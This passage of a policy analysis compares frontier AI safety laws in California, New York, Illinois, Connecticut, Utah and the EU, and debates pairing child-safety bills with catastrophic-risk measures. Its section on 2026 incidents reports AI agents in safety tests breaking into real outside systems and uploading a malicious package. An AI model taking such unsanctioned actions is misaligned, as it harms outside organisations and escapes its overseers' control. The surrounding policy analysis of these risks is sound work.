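The remaining duties were close to what leading developers already did. *What They Are Saying*, from the Office of Senator Scott Wiener, describes SB 53 as turning voluntary commitments into law without any new liability for harm. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025 (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report*, 2026). For those companies, the main effect of SB 53 is that they can no longer stop publishing frameworks or quietly break the promises in them.

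Anthropic supported SB 53. Meta called it a positive step and OpenAI said it was pleased with the result, though neither campaigned for it. The trade groups CCIA and the Chamber of Progress had come to support California's chatbot law, but they asked Newsom to veto SB 53. The bill became law anyway, and perhaps the developers' attitude mattered more than the trade groups'. The Senate's final vote was 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

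### New York's rewritten law

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in 2025. Its original version was closer to SB 1047 than the amended one. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the original required yearly independent audits and prohibited large developers from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

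Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to veto New York's RAISE Act unless legislators replaced its text with that of California's SB 53, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Her first proposal copied SB 53 almost word for word, and City & State New York (2025) reports that legislative leaders strengthened it somewhat. New York governors can sign a bill on the understanding that the legislature will amend it the following year. Hochul did so with the RAISE Act on December 19, 2025, a week after President Trump's order against state AI laws.

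Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amended RAISE Act on March 27, 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The amendments repealed the earlier text, including its audit requirement and its ban on risky deployment. That ban had existed on paper for about three months.

The final Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and is stricter than California's law in a few respects. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write further rules without another vote in the legislature. Large developers must also file a statement of their ownership and contact details before developing or deploying a frontier model in the state, and pay a share of the office's costs, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*.

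In both California and New York, legislators voted for a release ban and the governor kept it from lasting. Those votes may have depended on legislators being able to expect the governor to demand changes. A campaign for a release ban that counts only legislative votes would overlook the governor's opposition.

### Illinois's audits and Connecticut's whistleblower rule

Illinois brought back the audits that California and New York had dropped. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on July 6, 2026. The House passed it unanimously, and only five senators, all Republicans, voted against it (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). Anthropic and OpenAI both supported it.

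Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* takes its thresholds and its definition of catastrophic risk from California. From January 2028, each large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the audit's result. The auditor gets access to unredacted documents, assesses the company's internal controls, and reports whether the company has substantially complied with the Act's framework and disclosure rules. Within 30 days, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

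For example, a company's framework might promise to test each new model on questions about biological weapons, and to add safeguards if the model answers more than 60% correctly. An auditor can check whether the company ran the test and acted on the score, but the Act does not ask the auditor to judge whether 60% was a safe threshold. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) describes the audits as confirming that companies comply with their own standards. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, which helped shape the bill, told Dougherty that a company could follow its framework faithfully and still release something dangerous. He wants outside evaluators to judge whether a model is ready for release.

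TechNet, an industry group, had the opposite worry, telling legislators that auditors would have to make highly subjective judgments without national standards or certification. Checking whether a company kept its own promises requires less subjective judgment than TechNet suggests, but auditors will still have to decide what counts as substantial compliance.

From January 2027, the Illinois law bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless they file a disclosure statement and pay a fee. The statement, like New York's, covers ownership and contacts. The requirement resembles a licensing rule, but the Act sets no safety test for accepting the statement, and the penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day.

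OpenAI supported the bill partly because it wanted consistent rules across states. Its representative told a Senate committee that the company preferred federal rules, but that matching laws in Illinois, California and New York could set a national direction. Legislators estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market. A developer that has to comply with California's law anyway loses little if other states copy its requirements, and it avoids conflicting ones.

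Connecticut adopted only whistleblower protection for employees of frontier developers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that New York's law has no whistleblower provisions. Other frontier-risk bills failed in 2026, including Utah's HB 286, which combined duties for frontier developers with child protection.

### The EU's duties for models with systemic risk

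Since August 2025, the AI Act has imposed separate duties on developers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk". It presumes that a model carries such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft. The evaluation includes adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave.

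The European duty to evaluate is more direct than anything in the American laws. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish its approach to assessing risks, but it sets no standard for the tests. But the public learns more under the American laws. Wiener's office points out that companies give their safety plans to a European regulator privately, whereas California's disclosures are less detailed but public.

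The Commission gained its enforcement powers over these models in August 2026. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, so the EU can remove a dangerous model from its market without approving each one in advance. It is unclear whether the Commission would use that power against a large American company. Schwab and colleagues cite the policy researcher Anton Leicht, who considers enforcement against frontier developers politically fragile.

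### Common duties and missing ones

The table compares SB 1047 with the four laws that regulate how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training computation | Over 10²⁶ FLOP, costing over $100 million | Over 10²⁶ FLOP | Over 10²⁶ FLOP | Over 10²⁶ FLOP | Over 10²⁵ FLOP |
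| Safety plan | Published | Published | Published | Published from 2028 | Given to the regulator |
| Incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | Without undue delay |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Under a separate directive |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No | No | From 2028 | No |
| Power to stop a release | Ban at unreasonable risk | None | None; earlier ban repealed | None | Regulator can restrict or recall |
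| Maximum fine | 30% of training computation cost | $1 million | $3 million | $3 million | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| In force | Never | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; main duties 2028 | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |

All four enacted laws require safety plans and incident reports, and three of the four jurisdictions protect whistleblowers. These measures give governments information about frontier development but mostly leave decisions about training and release to the developers. Later laws can add requirements that earlier ones left out. California dropped an audit requirement in 2025 to meet opposition, and Illinois enacted one ten months later with the support of two of the largest developers.

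No legislature appears to have required licenses for frontier models, capped training computation or banned superintelligence, measures that are central to several of the transition plans. China comes closest to licensing. Since 2023, companies there have had to pass a security assessment and register before offering many generative AI services to the public. But China's internet regulator, not its legislature, led the drafting of those rules, and they mainly serve to control content.

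The United Kingdom has enacted none of the common duties. The Labour Party promised binding regulation of the few companies developing the most powerful models in its 2024 manifesto and won that year's election, but its government does not appear to have introduced a frontier bill by early December 2026. Britain relies instead on its AI Security Institute, which tests models with the developers' cooperation.

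### Incidents, software flaws and resignations in 2026

Schwab and colleagues note that in July 2026 the AI Security Institute and two frontier developers each reported that AI agents had taken unsanctioned action against real systems and people during safety tests. The institute recorded nineteen such events in ten test runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Meta and Google confirmed similar intrusions, as CNN reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026) and The Indian Express in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout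 by Google’s AI* (September 2026).

California's law probably did not require the developers to report these intrusions. A theft of model weights or a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury. Other harm counts only if it results from a catastrophic risk, which has a threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls can count even if no one is hurt, but Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its four cases.

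SB 1047 would have required reports of any incident that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, including incidents in which a model acted without a user's request. That might have covered some of these cases. Schwab and colleagues cite a comparison of the California and EU incident rules that also found no duty to report near misses. This gap is serious because near misses are the main warning a government can get before a catastrophe.

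AI also found software flaws in record numbers. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026) reports that the 2026 total had passed 100,000 by mid-November, more than double the figure for all of 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI, but the share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%. The public could notice the problem in October, when the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation limited access to their sites because of critical flaws in the programming language PHP (TechTarget, *PHP2Shell postmortem*, December 2026). Because finding a flaw lets defenders fix it, people may see these discoveries as a benefit of AI as much as a danger.

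Public attention to AI risk surged after Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September and warned that AI could cause human extinction, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (September 2026). David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit by early October and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed.

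Frontier risk was therefore much more prominent by the end of 2026, as polls that autumn also found. But it had not yet caused harm as visible as a forged nude or a teenager's suicide. The known victims of the test incidents were mostly organizations whose systems a model had entered, and the people who resigned were warning about the future.

Illinois's sponsors had already presented the danger in two ways. In the Illinois Senate Democrats' statement *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*, Senator Mary Edly-Allen spoke of acting "before a preventable catastrophe occurs". Representative Daniel Didech told Dougherty that the harms were not theoretical, and cited what he called the first AI-inspired mass shooting and an AI-assisted attack on a municipal water utility. Didech was using present harms to argue for a law about much larger ones, and his examples would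 not necessarily meet the Act's definition of catastrophic risk.

The incidents could not have prompted the state frontier laws, because Pritzker signed the last of them before Anthropic disclosed its first case on July 30. California's two laws on AI evaluators and auditors followed in September, but most other legislatures had finished their sessions by July. The 2027 sessions will be a better test of whether the incidents changed any votes.

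### Congress after the midterm elections

Congress does not appear to have enacted any frontier-risk measure by early December 2026. The AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, for instance, was still a bill. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a stricter bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, in September 2025. It would require developers of the most advanced systems to join a federal testing program before deploying them. Both bills have the same early-January deadline as the child-safety bills.

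Anthropic had also been circulating a draft bill, which Politico published on October 16. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026) reports that safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Under the draft, evaluators would not need a license, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Under SB 1047, the developer would have had the initial burden of assessing the model and holding it back if the risk was unreasonable. Anthropic's draft would also override some state laws. The company said this wording was not precise enough and that it would rewrite it.

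Brennen reports that the Trump administration recently restricted or delayed the release of cutting-edge models on national-security grounds while opposing state frontier laws. These measures go further than any federal frontier law allows for, and a later administration could drop them without a vote in Congress.

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (November 2026), expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026) judges that strong AI legislation has become much more likely but would still need President Trump's signature. In early November, he said he didn't mind guardrails. But on November 19, he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's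 *Trump warns against robust regulations...* (November 2026). Without his support, Congress would have to override a veto.

A federal law could also weaken existing protections. Illinois lets developers follow designated federal rules instead of its own, but only if those rules include equivalent incident reporting and independent audits. If Congress passed a weaker law that overrode state laws, that condition would no longer preserve the audit requirement.

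## Can child-safety bills carry frontier-risk measures?

Child-safety bills have so far carried very little frontier regulation into law. In 2026, at least five state legislatures considered bills that covered both harm to children and catastrophic risk from frontier models. Only Connecticut's passed, and its frontier provisions protect whistleblowers but do not require safety plans.

A frontier bill can also borrow from child-safety laws without mentioning children. It can reuse tools that legislatures have already accepted for chatbots and deepfakes, such as incident reports, risk assessments and lawsuits. Some of these suit catastrophic risk well, but those that apply only after someone is hurt do not.

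### Utah's HB 286

Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah who used to work for Google, introduced HB 286 in January 2026. The bill, the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026), applied most of its duties to companies that had trained a model with at least 10²⁶ FLOP and had annual revenue of at least $500 million. Each company would have had to publish and follow a public safety plan for catastrophic risks. It would also have needed a child protection plan if it ran a chatbot that minors were likely to use and that had at least a million monthly users. Before releasing a new model, each company would have had to publish summaries of its risk assessments and say how involved outside evaluators had been.

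The bill gave developers 15 days to report a safety incident to the state's AI office, and 24 hours to alert the authorities if a critical incident put someone in imminent danger. A child safety incident meant chatbot behavior toward a minor that would count as intentionally or recklessly causing death, injury or severe emotional distress if a human did it. Fines were up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Employees whose company punished them for reporting a danger could sue for reinstatement and double back pay.

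The bill had early support in the House, where a committee recommended it 8–0 on January 27, with two members absent (Utah House of Representatives (2026)). Utah Public Radio's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House* describes a floor debate in which Fiefia told the story of a teenager named Adam, who he said had used a chatbot to learn how to end his life. Fiefia alleged that the company had rushed the chatbot out to beat a competitor and had not followed its own safety protocols. This argument connects the bill's child-safety and frontier-risk halves. If a broken safety promise can lead to a child's death, the state has a reason to make such promises enforceable, and the same law can cover promises about biological weapons.

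Supporters released a poll with the bill in which 90% of Utah voters supported requiring AI developers to adopt protocols that manage critical risks and protect children, including 76% who supported it strongly, according to Utah Policy's press release *Rep. Doug Fiefia introduces legislation to protect children and public* (2026). KSL's *Deadly AI relationships with children* (2026) reports that two advocacy groups that backed the bill, Secure AI Project and Encode AI, commissioned the poll. The question combined both aims, so the answers do not show how many voters would have supported the catastrophic-risk protocols alone.

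The White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs' *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), a one-sentence memo dated February 12, called the bill "unfixable" and contrary to the administration's AI agenda. According to Axios' *Scoop*, White House officials had spent two weeks urging Fiefia to drop the bill and had offered no changes that would make it acceptable.

The House then "circled" the bill, Utah's term for putting it on hold during floor debate. Utah Public Radio places the motion a few days after the memo, but PRIA (2026), a policy-tracking service, dates it in its bill log to February 5, a week before the memo. The earlier date could still fall within the two weeks of lobbying. The bill never got a final vote, and on March 6, the last day of the session, the House killed it by striking its enacting clause.

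Utah's Republican leaders also had doubts. In January, before the memo, Senate Majority Leader Kirk Cullimore told the Deseret News that the state should keep a "super light touch" on AI development and concentrate on the effects of existing systems. House Speaker Mike Schultz later said he could understand the administration's concerns about a state legislating on national security, according to the Utah News Dispatch's *As White House blocks Utah AI bill, other chatbot and deepfake regulations*. Fiefia had told the committee that the bill would not touch development and would only have companies report incidents and explain how they would keep children and the public safe.

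President Trump's order against state AI laws exempted child safety, but the exemption did not help Utah's HB 286. The law firm Mintz explains in its *White House AI Policy Update* that the order does not exempt every law that invokes children, and that the administration seems to have kept discretion to oppose laws it considers onerous. Parents who had lost children to online harms wrote to Utah's leaders, supporting the bill and criticizing the White House for offering no specific objection or amendment.

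### The chatbot bill of the same session

Fiefia also sponsored HB 438, the Companion Chatbot Safety Act, which contained no frontier-risk measures. According to the Better Utah Institute, a state advocacy group, the final version would have required crisis referrals, reminders every three hours for minors, and parental controls. An earlier version required the reminders every hour. Fines would have reached $2,500 per violation, a small fraction of the penalties in HB 286.

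The House passed HB 438 by 68 votes to 1 on February 20, eight days after the White House memo on the other bill. Schultz had said the House would "for sure" move it forward, and Cullimore, its Senate floor sponsor, had predicted support there. But on March 5 the Senate rejected it, with 15 senators against and 12 in favor, three short of the 15 votes it needed in the 29-member chamber. PBS Utah's *What's Next for Bills That Didn't Pass the Legislature* (2026) attributes the failure of both bills to concerns over some of their provisions, without identifying which ones troubled the Senate. Governor Spencer Cox called the chatbot bill's defeat one of his frustrations of the session and said he hoped the bill would return.

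The two bills had the same sponsor and went before the same House in the same month, and the sponsor and supporters cited the deaths of teenagers in arguing for both. HB 438 got 68 votes, but HB 286 never got a vote. The most likely reason is that the frontier half of HB 286 drew opposition from the White House, which had not publicly objected to HB 438. Cox said the White House wanted states to do everything they could to protect children. Child safety made HB 286 easier to argue for, but its opponents still treated it as a frontier bill.

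This is only one case, and the bills differed in other ways. HB 286 had far larger fines, incident reporting and whistleblower suits, any of which could have drawn opposition, and the White House never gave its reasons. HB 438 dropped the frontier duties and still failed. If senators disliked new rules on AI companies in general, they might have voted down HB 286 even if the White House had stayed neutral.

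### Combined bills in four other states

Pluribus News' *AI bills fuse existential threat with child safety* found bills like Fiefia's in Illinois, Nebraska and Tennessee in the same year. Connecticut instead put a few frontier provisions into a large online safety act.

| State | Combined bill | Result | Narrower bills in the same session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utah | HB 286 | No final House vote | Chatbot bill passed the House, failed in the Senate |
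| Nebraska | LB 1083 | Left committee; postponed indefinitely | Chatbot rules enacted as part of another bill |
| Tennessee | HB 1898 and SB 2171 | Passed the House 94–0; died in the Senate | Chatbot bill enacted, but only as a study |
| Illinois | HB 4705 | Sent back to the House Rules Committee | Frontier bill SB 315 enacted |
| Connecticut | SB 5 | Enacted | Chatbot rules included in SB 5 |

Nebraska is the closest comparison. On February 9, one committee heard Senator Tanya Storer's combined bill, LB 1083, and Senator Eliot Bostar's LB 1185, which covered only chatbots. Storer argued that her bill complied with the president's order because the order let states protect minors. The state attorney general's office supported her bill, and nobody testified against either one, according to the Nebraska Legislature's *AI safety regulations considered*. The combined bill reached the floor calendar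 in March with a committee amendment, but the legislature postponed it indefinitely on April 17 (LegiScan's *NE LB1083* (2026)). Bostar's bill had already become law as part of a larger bill, LB 525, which the governor signed on April 14, according to Ungovr (2026).

Industry support probably helped Bostar. Emily Allen of Tech Nebraska, a trade association, backed his bill partly because it created no private right of action and did not make developers automatically liable for what others did with their products. Storer's bill would also have allowed technical flexibility and self-written standards, since developers would have drafted their own plans. But it would have applied to the training of frontier models as well as to chatbots, and let the attorney general update its key definitions from 2027.

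Andrew Doris of the Secure AI Project, which supported Tennessee's AI safety bill, told a state advisory council that the White House had reviewed the bill and that its sponsors had incorporated the feedback (StateScoop, *AI safety bill advancing in Tennessee was narrowed after White House feedback*, 2026). The amendments narrowed the definition of catastrophic risk, replaced full disclosure of internal documents with public summaries, and excluded chatbots in video games and customer service.

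It is uncertain how much of the frontier half survived. StateScoop describes catastrophic-risk duties that were still in the bill in mid-April. But Citizen Portal's *Committee narrows AI bill to child‑safety reporting and transparency; advances to calendar* (2026), a machine-written summary of an earlier Senate hearing, describes an amendment that reduced the bill to child safety. The Senate sent its version back to committee on April 15. The House passed its own the next day, 94 to 0 (LegiScan's *TN HB1898* (2026)), and BillTrack50 (2026) lists the Senate bill as dead on April 24. White House opposition cannot fully explain these failures, because this bill failed after its sponsors had accepted White House edits.

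The outcome in Illinois was the opposite of what we would expect if child-safety provisions helped frontier-risk measures pass. HB 4705, which combined the two, went back to the Rules Committee on March 27, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *HB4705* (2026). SB 315, which covered frontier models and required outside audits, passed the House unanimously and became law. Supporters may have moved their effort from one bill to the other, so HB 4705's failure doesn't necessarily mean that legislators rejected it. But SB 315 shows that a frontier bill can win very broad support without a child protection plan.

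Connecticut's SB 5 passed the Senate 32–4 and the House 131–17 (IBTimes UK's *Connecticut Lawmakers Pass Landmark Bill Banning AI Sex Chatbots for Minors*, 2026). Its 39 sections also cover hiring software, social media, provenance data and notices of AI-related layoffs (Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five*). Since October 2026, frontier developers may not retaliate against employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risk. From January 2027, the largest must also run an anonymous reporting channel and tell employees what happens to their reports. Kilpatrick's *Connecticut Enacts New AI Legislation* notes that, unlike California, Connecticut requires no safety plans. A modest frontier provision in an act this broad attracts little attention and gives legislators little reason to vote against the rest.

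Only one of the five bills succeeded, which is a poor record, but most AI bills fail. The five were also not independent tests. Doris supported the bills in Utah, Nebraska and Tennessee, and the Tennessee and Illinois bills had the same title, so several legislatures were in effect considering one campaign's template. These results cannot establish that combining child safety with frontier risk lowers a bill's chances, but they do show that adding child safety does not reliably protect a frontier measure, even where almost everyone supports the child-safety half.

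### Tools that work before the harm

HB 286 is useful for comparing legal tools because it would have applied the same ones to both kinds of risk. It required two written plans, with nearly parallel sections on each. Each plan would have had to describe how the company follows recognized standards, assesses and reduces risks, uses outside evaluators, updates the plan, responds to incidents and makes sure its staff carry the plan out.

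The public safety plan also had to set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, explain how risk assessments affect the decision to release a model, protect unreleased models from theft, and cover the company's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model might evade oversight. These additions concern dangers that can arise before any customer uses the product. Protocols in chatbot laws mostly cover how a company should respond to a user, and when a user mentions suicide, there is at least an accepted first step of referring them to a crisis line. Nobody has a comparably simple procedure for a model that evades its developer's control. Legislators can therefore easily extend the duty to write a plan to frontier risks, but doing so does not give companies the knowledge they need to write a good one.

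Incident reporting also transfers, if legislators change what counts as an incident. A chatbot with millions of users will produce many conversations that go wrong, and a regulator can look for patterns in them. For catastrophic risk, the reports have to cover near misses, which HB 286 did better than California's SB 53. HB 286 would have counted unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights even if nobody was hurt, as well as a loss of control that showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. Some of the intrusions that AI agents carried out during safety tests in 2026 might have qualified. However, the bill did not define loss of control, so a developer could have argued that a badly configured test did not count.

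The two risks are also visible to different people. A mother can read her son's conversations with a chatbot and report them, and HB 286 would have let any member of the public make such a report. Hardly anyone outside a frontier company can see a model misbehave in testing. Whistleblower protection makes it safer for insiders to report what they see, which may be why it belongs in a frontier bill even though most chatbot laws don't include it.

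Risk assessment before release is potentially the most valuable tool to borrow, because it happens while the company can still change its plans. A California law will require it for companion chatbots from July 2027. The *Parents & Kids Safe AI Act* (2026), the ballot initiative that led to the law, would also have required independent audits, with the reports sent to the state. Illinois has since required audits of frontier developers. The child-safety and frontier rules use much the same checks, although the risks they address have little in common.

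Catastrophic risk is harder to assess well. Testers can simulate thousands of conversations with distressed teenagers and count the bad replies, but they can't safely let a model help release a pathogen to see whether it succeeds. They rely instead on substitutes such as exam questions and simulated attacks. A duty that takes effect at release also comes too late for some dangers, because a model can escape or be stolen during testing. HB 286 was meant to cover that period by requiring quarterly reports to the state on the risks of internal use. But like the laws in California and New York, it did not forbid the release of a model that did badly in its assessment.

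Age checks have almost no direct use against frontier risks, because they are meant to protect vulnerable users from a product, and people who misuse a model may be any age. A closer equivalent is verifying customers' identities before giving them access to a model's most dangerous abilities or to the computing power needed to train such a model. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required this for computing power. HB 438 would have shielded operators from some liability if they used state-approved age verification, and a legislature could offer similar protection to developers that verify identities. None of these measures helps if the danger comes from the model itself rather than from a customer.

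### Damages and removal after the harm

A removal deadline works for intimate images because the injury grows as more people see the picture, so taking it down prevents further harm. If a chatbot gives someone a working method for making a pathogen, deleting the conversation 48 hours later doesn't erase that person's notes or contain a pathogen already released. If thieves post a model's weights online, a removal order might slow the spread, but each downloaded copy can run without the developer.

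For frontier models, the useful equivalent of removing content is the power to switch a model off. The EU can order a developer to restrict or recall a model, and the developer can comply quickly if the model runs only on its own servers. Regulators have to act before the damage occurs, so they depend on incident reports and assessments for warning. A deadline that starts with a victim's complaint would come too late.

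Lawsuits can help reduce frontier risks, though less than they help with chatbot harms. The prospect of damages gives a company a reason to take precautions, but only up to the amount it can pay. Suppose a precaution costs $500 million and lowers the chance of a $1 trillion disaster by 0.1 percentage points. On average it prevents $1 billion of harm, so it is worth taking. But a company with $200 billion to lose would save an average of only $200 million in damages, because victims would bear the rest, so on financial grounds alone it would skip the precaution. Compulsory insurance would narrow this gap, but no insurer could cover losses of that size without government backing, and a large enough catastrophe might leave no claimants or courts.

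No remedy can undo a teenager's death, but damages and new laws can still protect other children, because companies and legislators can learn from one case before the next. With chatbots, this took several years and several deaths. Learning from each case fails if the first case is a pandemic, and fails completely if it is human extinction.

Suits over smaller harms could still help prevent larger ones. If a model helps someone damage a water utility, a lawsuit may lead the developer to fix a weakness that a more capable model would share. Private suits can also begin before a catastrophe if they concern an injury that has already happened, such as the firing of a whistleblower. HB 286 let employees sue, but not the general public, so it allowed private suits where they could bring out information early. The restriction also appealed to conservatives. In the Washington Examiner's *Why is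 the White House trying to kill common-sense AI legislation* (2026), Justin Haskins of the Heartland Institute listed the lack of a private right of action for trial lawyers among the bill's merits.

### Sinking the popular half

Child-safety advocates have reason to be wary of sharing a bill with frontier-risk measures. HB 286's child protection plans failed with the rest of the bill, although Cullimore and Cox both favored protecting children from chatbots. A dispute over national security doesn't help a parent who wants crisis referrals this year.

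Sponsors can file a separate child-safety bill alongside the combined one. Fiefia filed a separate chatbot bill, and Nebraska's legislators enacted one while the combined bill was pending. With two bills, the popular measures can pass even if the frontier ones fail. But the separate bill also makes it easier for legislators to drop the combined one. After voting 68 to 1 to protect children from chatbots, House members have less need to justify dropping HB 286 to grieving parents. Combining the subjects puts pressure on reluctant legislators only if no other child-safety bill is available, which is also when the children's measures are most at risk of failing.

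### Diluting the frontier half

A second danger is that the combined bill passes with frontier duties too weak to matter. Tennessee's sponsors narrowed the frontier duties in their bill before the vote, and Connecticut enacted only the whistleblower rules. Enforcement could weaken the duties further, because an office that receives both child-safety and frontier-risk reports will probably spend most of its time on the child-safety ones. Those incidents will be far more common, and the families will be waiting for answers.

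Bills that cover only one subject also get weaker. Legislators removed audits from SB 53, which had nothing to do with children. Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* describes six chatbot bills, in Republican and Democratic states, that closely followed Oregon's law but added exceptions that protect AI companies from liability in some circumstances. Sam Hiner of the Young People's Alliance, who campaigned for an alternative in Hawaii, worried that legislators would think they had fixed the problem while children remained unprotected.

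His worry applies at least as much to frontier laws, since voters can't easily tell whether a safety plan is working. Supporters of a modest first law can point to Illinois's audits, which went beyond California's law. Whether a weak provision leads to a stronger one probably depends on the evidence it produces. Whistleblower rules and incident reports can produce evidence that justifies further duties, unlike a general statement about responsible AI.

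### Child safety and preemption in one package

Child-safety bills can include other measures, such as a clause that overrides state frontier laws. In March 2026, Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, released a draft federal framework with a duty of care toward children. In *America Needs One Rulebook for Artificial Intelligence*, Blackburn presented it as the national standard that President Trump had asked for. *US Sen. Blackburn proposes AI framework to protect children, copyrights*, from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, explains that Democrats who opposed the framework would also be rejecting the Kids Online Safety Act, which was part of the draft and which Senator Richard Blumenthal and other Democrats had spent years trying to pass.

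By June, the White House and Blackburn were working on a package combining the Senate's version of that act with a narrower override of state laws, according to The Daily Signal's *Republicans Face Last Chance Before Midterms to Protect Kids From Online Threats* (2026). A conservative leader who had doubts about the override called the package the White House's last chance to win over part of a "populist AI revolt". The popularity of child safety was therefore useful to people who wanted fewer state AI laws as well as to those who wanted more.

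Exceptions for children do not solve this problem for frontier laws. PYMNTS's *Sen. Blackburn Releases Discussion Draft of Bill to Set Federal 'Framework'* (2026) reports that Blackburn's draft would let state attorneys general keep enforcing child protection, and hold developers liable for defective or unreasonably dangerous products. A children's group could accept those terms and have no further reason to fight for the safety plans and incident reports in California's SB 53.

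Supporters of combined bills can reply that the danger exists whether or not they write any, since members of Congress have already tried to attach preemption to the annual defense bill. A state law that covers both subjects might keep child-safety groups interested in its frontier-risk provisions. But the child-safety provisions in Tennessee's HB 286 did not deter the trade group NetChoice from arguing that the bill conflicted with federal AI policy. The bill also contained a standard clause keeping the rest of the act in force if a court struck down any part, so a federal law that displaced the public safety plan could have left only the child protection plan in force.

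## Should frontier-safety campaigners start from present harms?

The best issue to start with seems to depend on the audience. Dozens of British legislators have signed a statement that mentions extinction risk, many of them after a private briefing, but members of the public seem more willing to act on harms that affect them more directly. Neither approach has yet produced a British law that limits frontier development.

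ControlAI, the group behind *A Narrow Path*, has tried both approaches in Britain.

### ControlAI's two campaigns

From December 2023 to June 2024, ControlAI campaigned to ban deepfakes across the whole supply chain, including the companies behind the tools as well as the people using them. ControlAI's *Campaign against Deepfakes* reports that 64 legislators from Westminster and the devolved parliaments publicly supported the policy. The group also drafted bills for Britain and the United States and formed a coalition of organizations, most from outside the AI-risk field.

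In December 2024, ControlAI began emailing British legislators it did not know and asking to brief them on extinction risk. After each briefing, staff asked the legislator to sign a public statement. By February 2026, the group had briefed more than 150 legislators and reported 112 supporters.

The statement asks for less than ControlAI wants. It notes that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have called reducing the risk of extinction a global priority, and warns that superintelligence would compromise national and global security. It asks the government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful AI systems. It does not mention a ban, a license or a pause, so a Labour member could sign it without going beyond the party's 2024 manifesto.

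| | Deepfake campaign | Extinction-risk campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Period | December 2023 to June 2024 | From December 2024 |
| Supporters | 64 | 112 by February 2026; 125 by May 5, 2026 |
| Supporters per month | 9 to 11 | About 8 |
| What they endorsed | A ban on deepfakes across the supply chain | A statement on extinction risk and binding regulation |
| Parliamentary activity | A motion in the Scottish Parliament | Two House of Lords debates and an amendment to a bill |

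The monthly rates are too close to show that either message works better. According to ControlAI's website, the second campaign began in March 2025, which would raise its rate to about nine a month. That campaign also slowed in 2026, gaining 13 supporters between February and early May, or roughly five a month. The most receptive legislators may have signed early, or staff may have spent more time on debates and amendments.

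The campaigns also differed in ways that had nothing to do with their message:

- **Parliament.** The general election of July 2024 fell between them and replaced about half the House of Commons.
- **The request.** The deepfake campaign had a specific policy and draft bills, while the later statement leaves the content of the regulation open.
- **Method.** The first campaign relied partly on a coalition and policy reports, and the second mainly on individual briefings.
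- **Publicity.** AI was far more capable, and more often in the news, by 2025.
- **Experience.** ControlAI had already run one parliamentary campaign when it started the other.

A fair comparison would also need the number of staff and meetings behind each campaign, and those figures are available only for the second.

### Alfour's argument and the replies

Gabriel Alfour, who devised the extinction-risk campaign, defended it in February 2026. He thinks most legislators have never heard the case against superintelligence, rather than having rejected it. In his view, a campaign has to get their attention, inform them, persuade them and help them act. He considers persuasion the easiest step, since people already care about staying alive. Policy experts had told ControlAI to focus on current issues because politicians would not listen to talk of extinction. Alfour offers the 112 signatures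 as proof that the experts were wrong.

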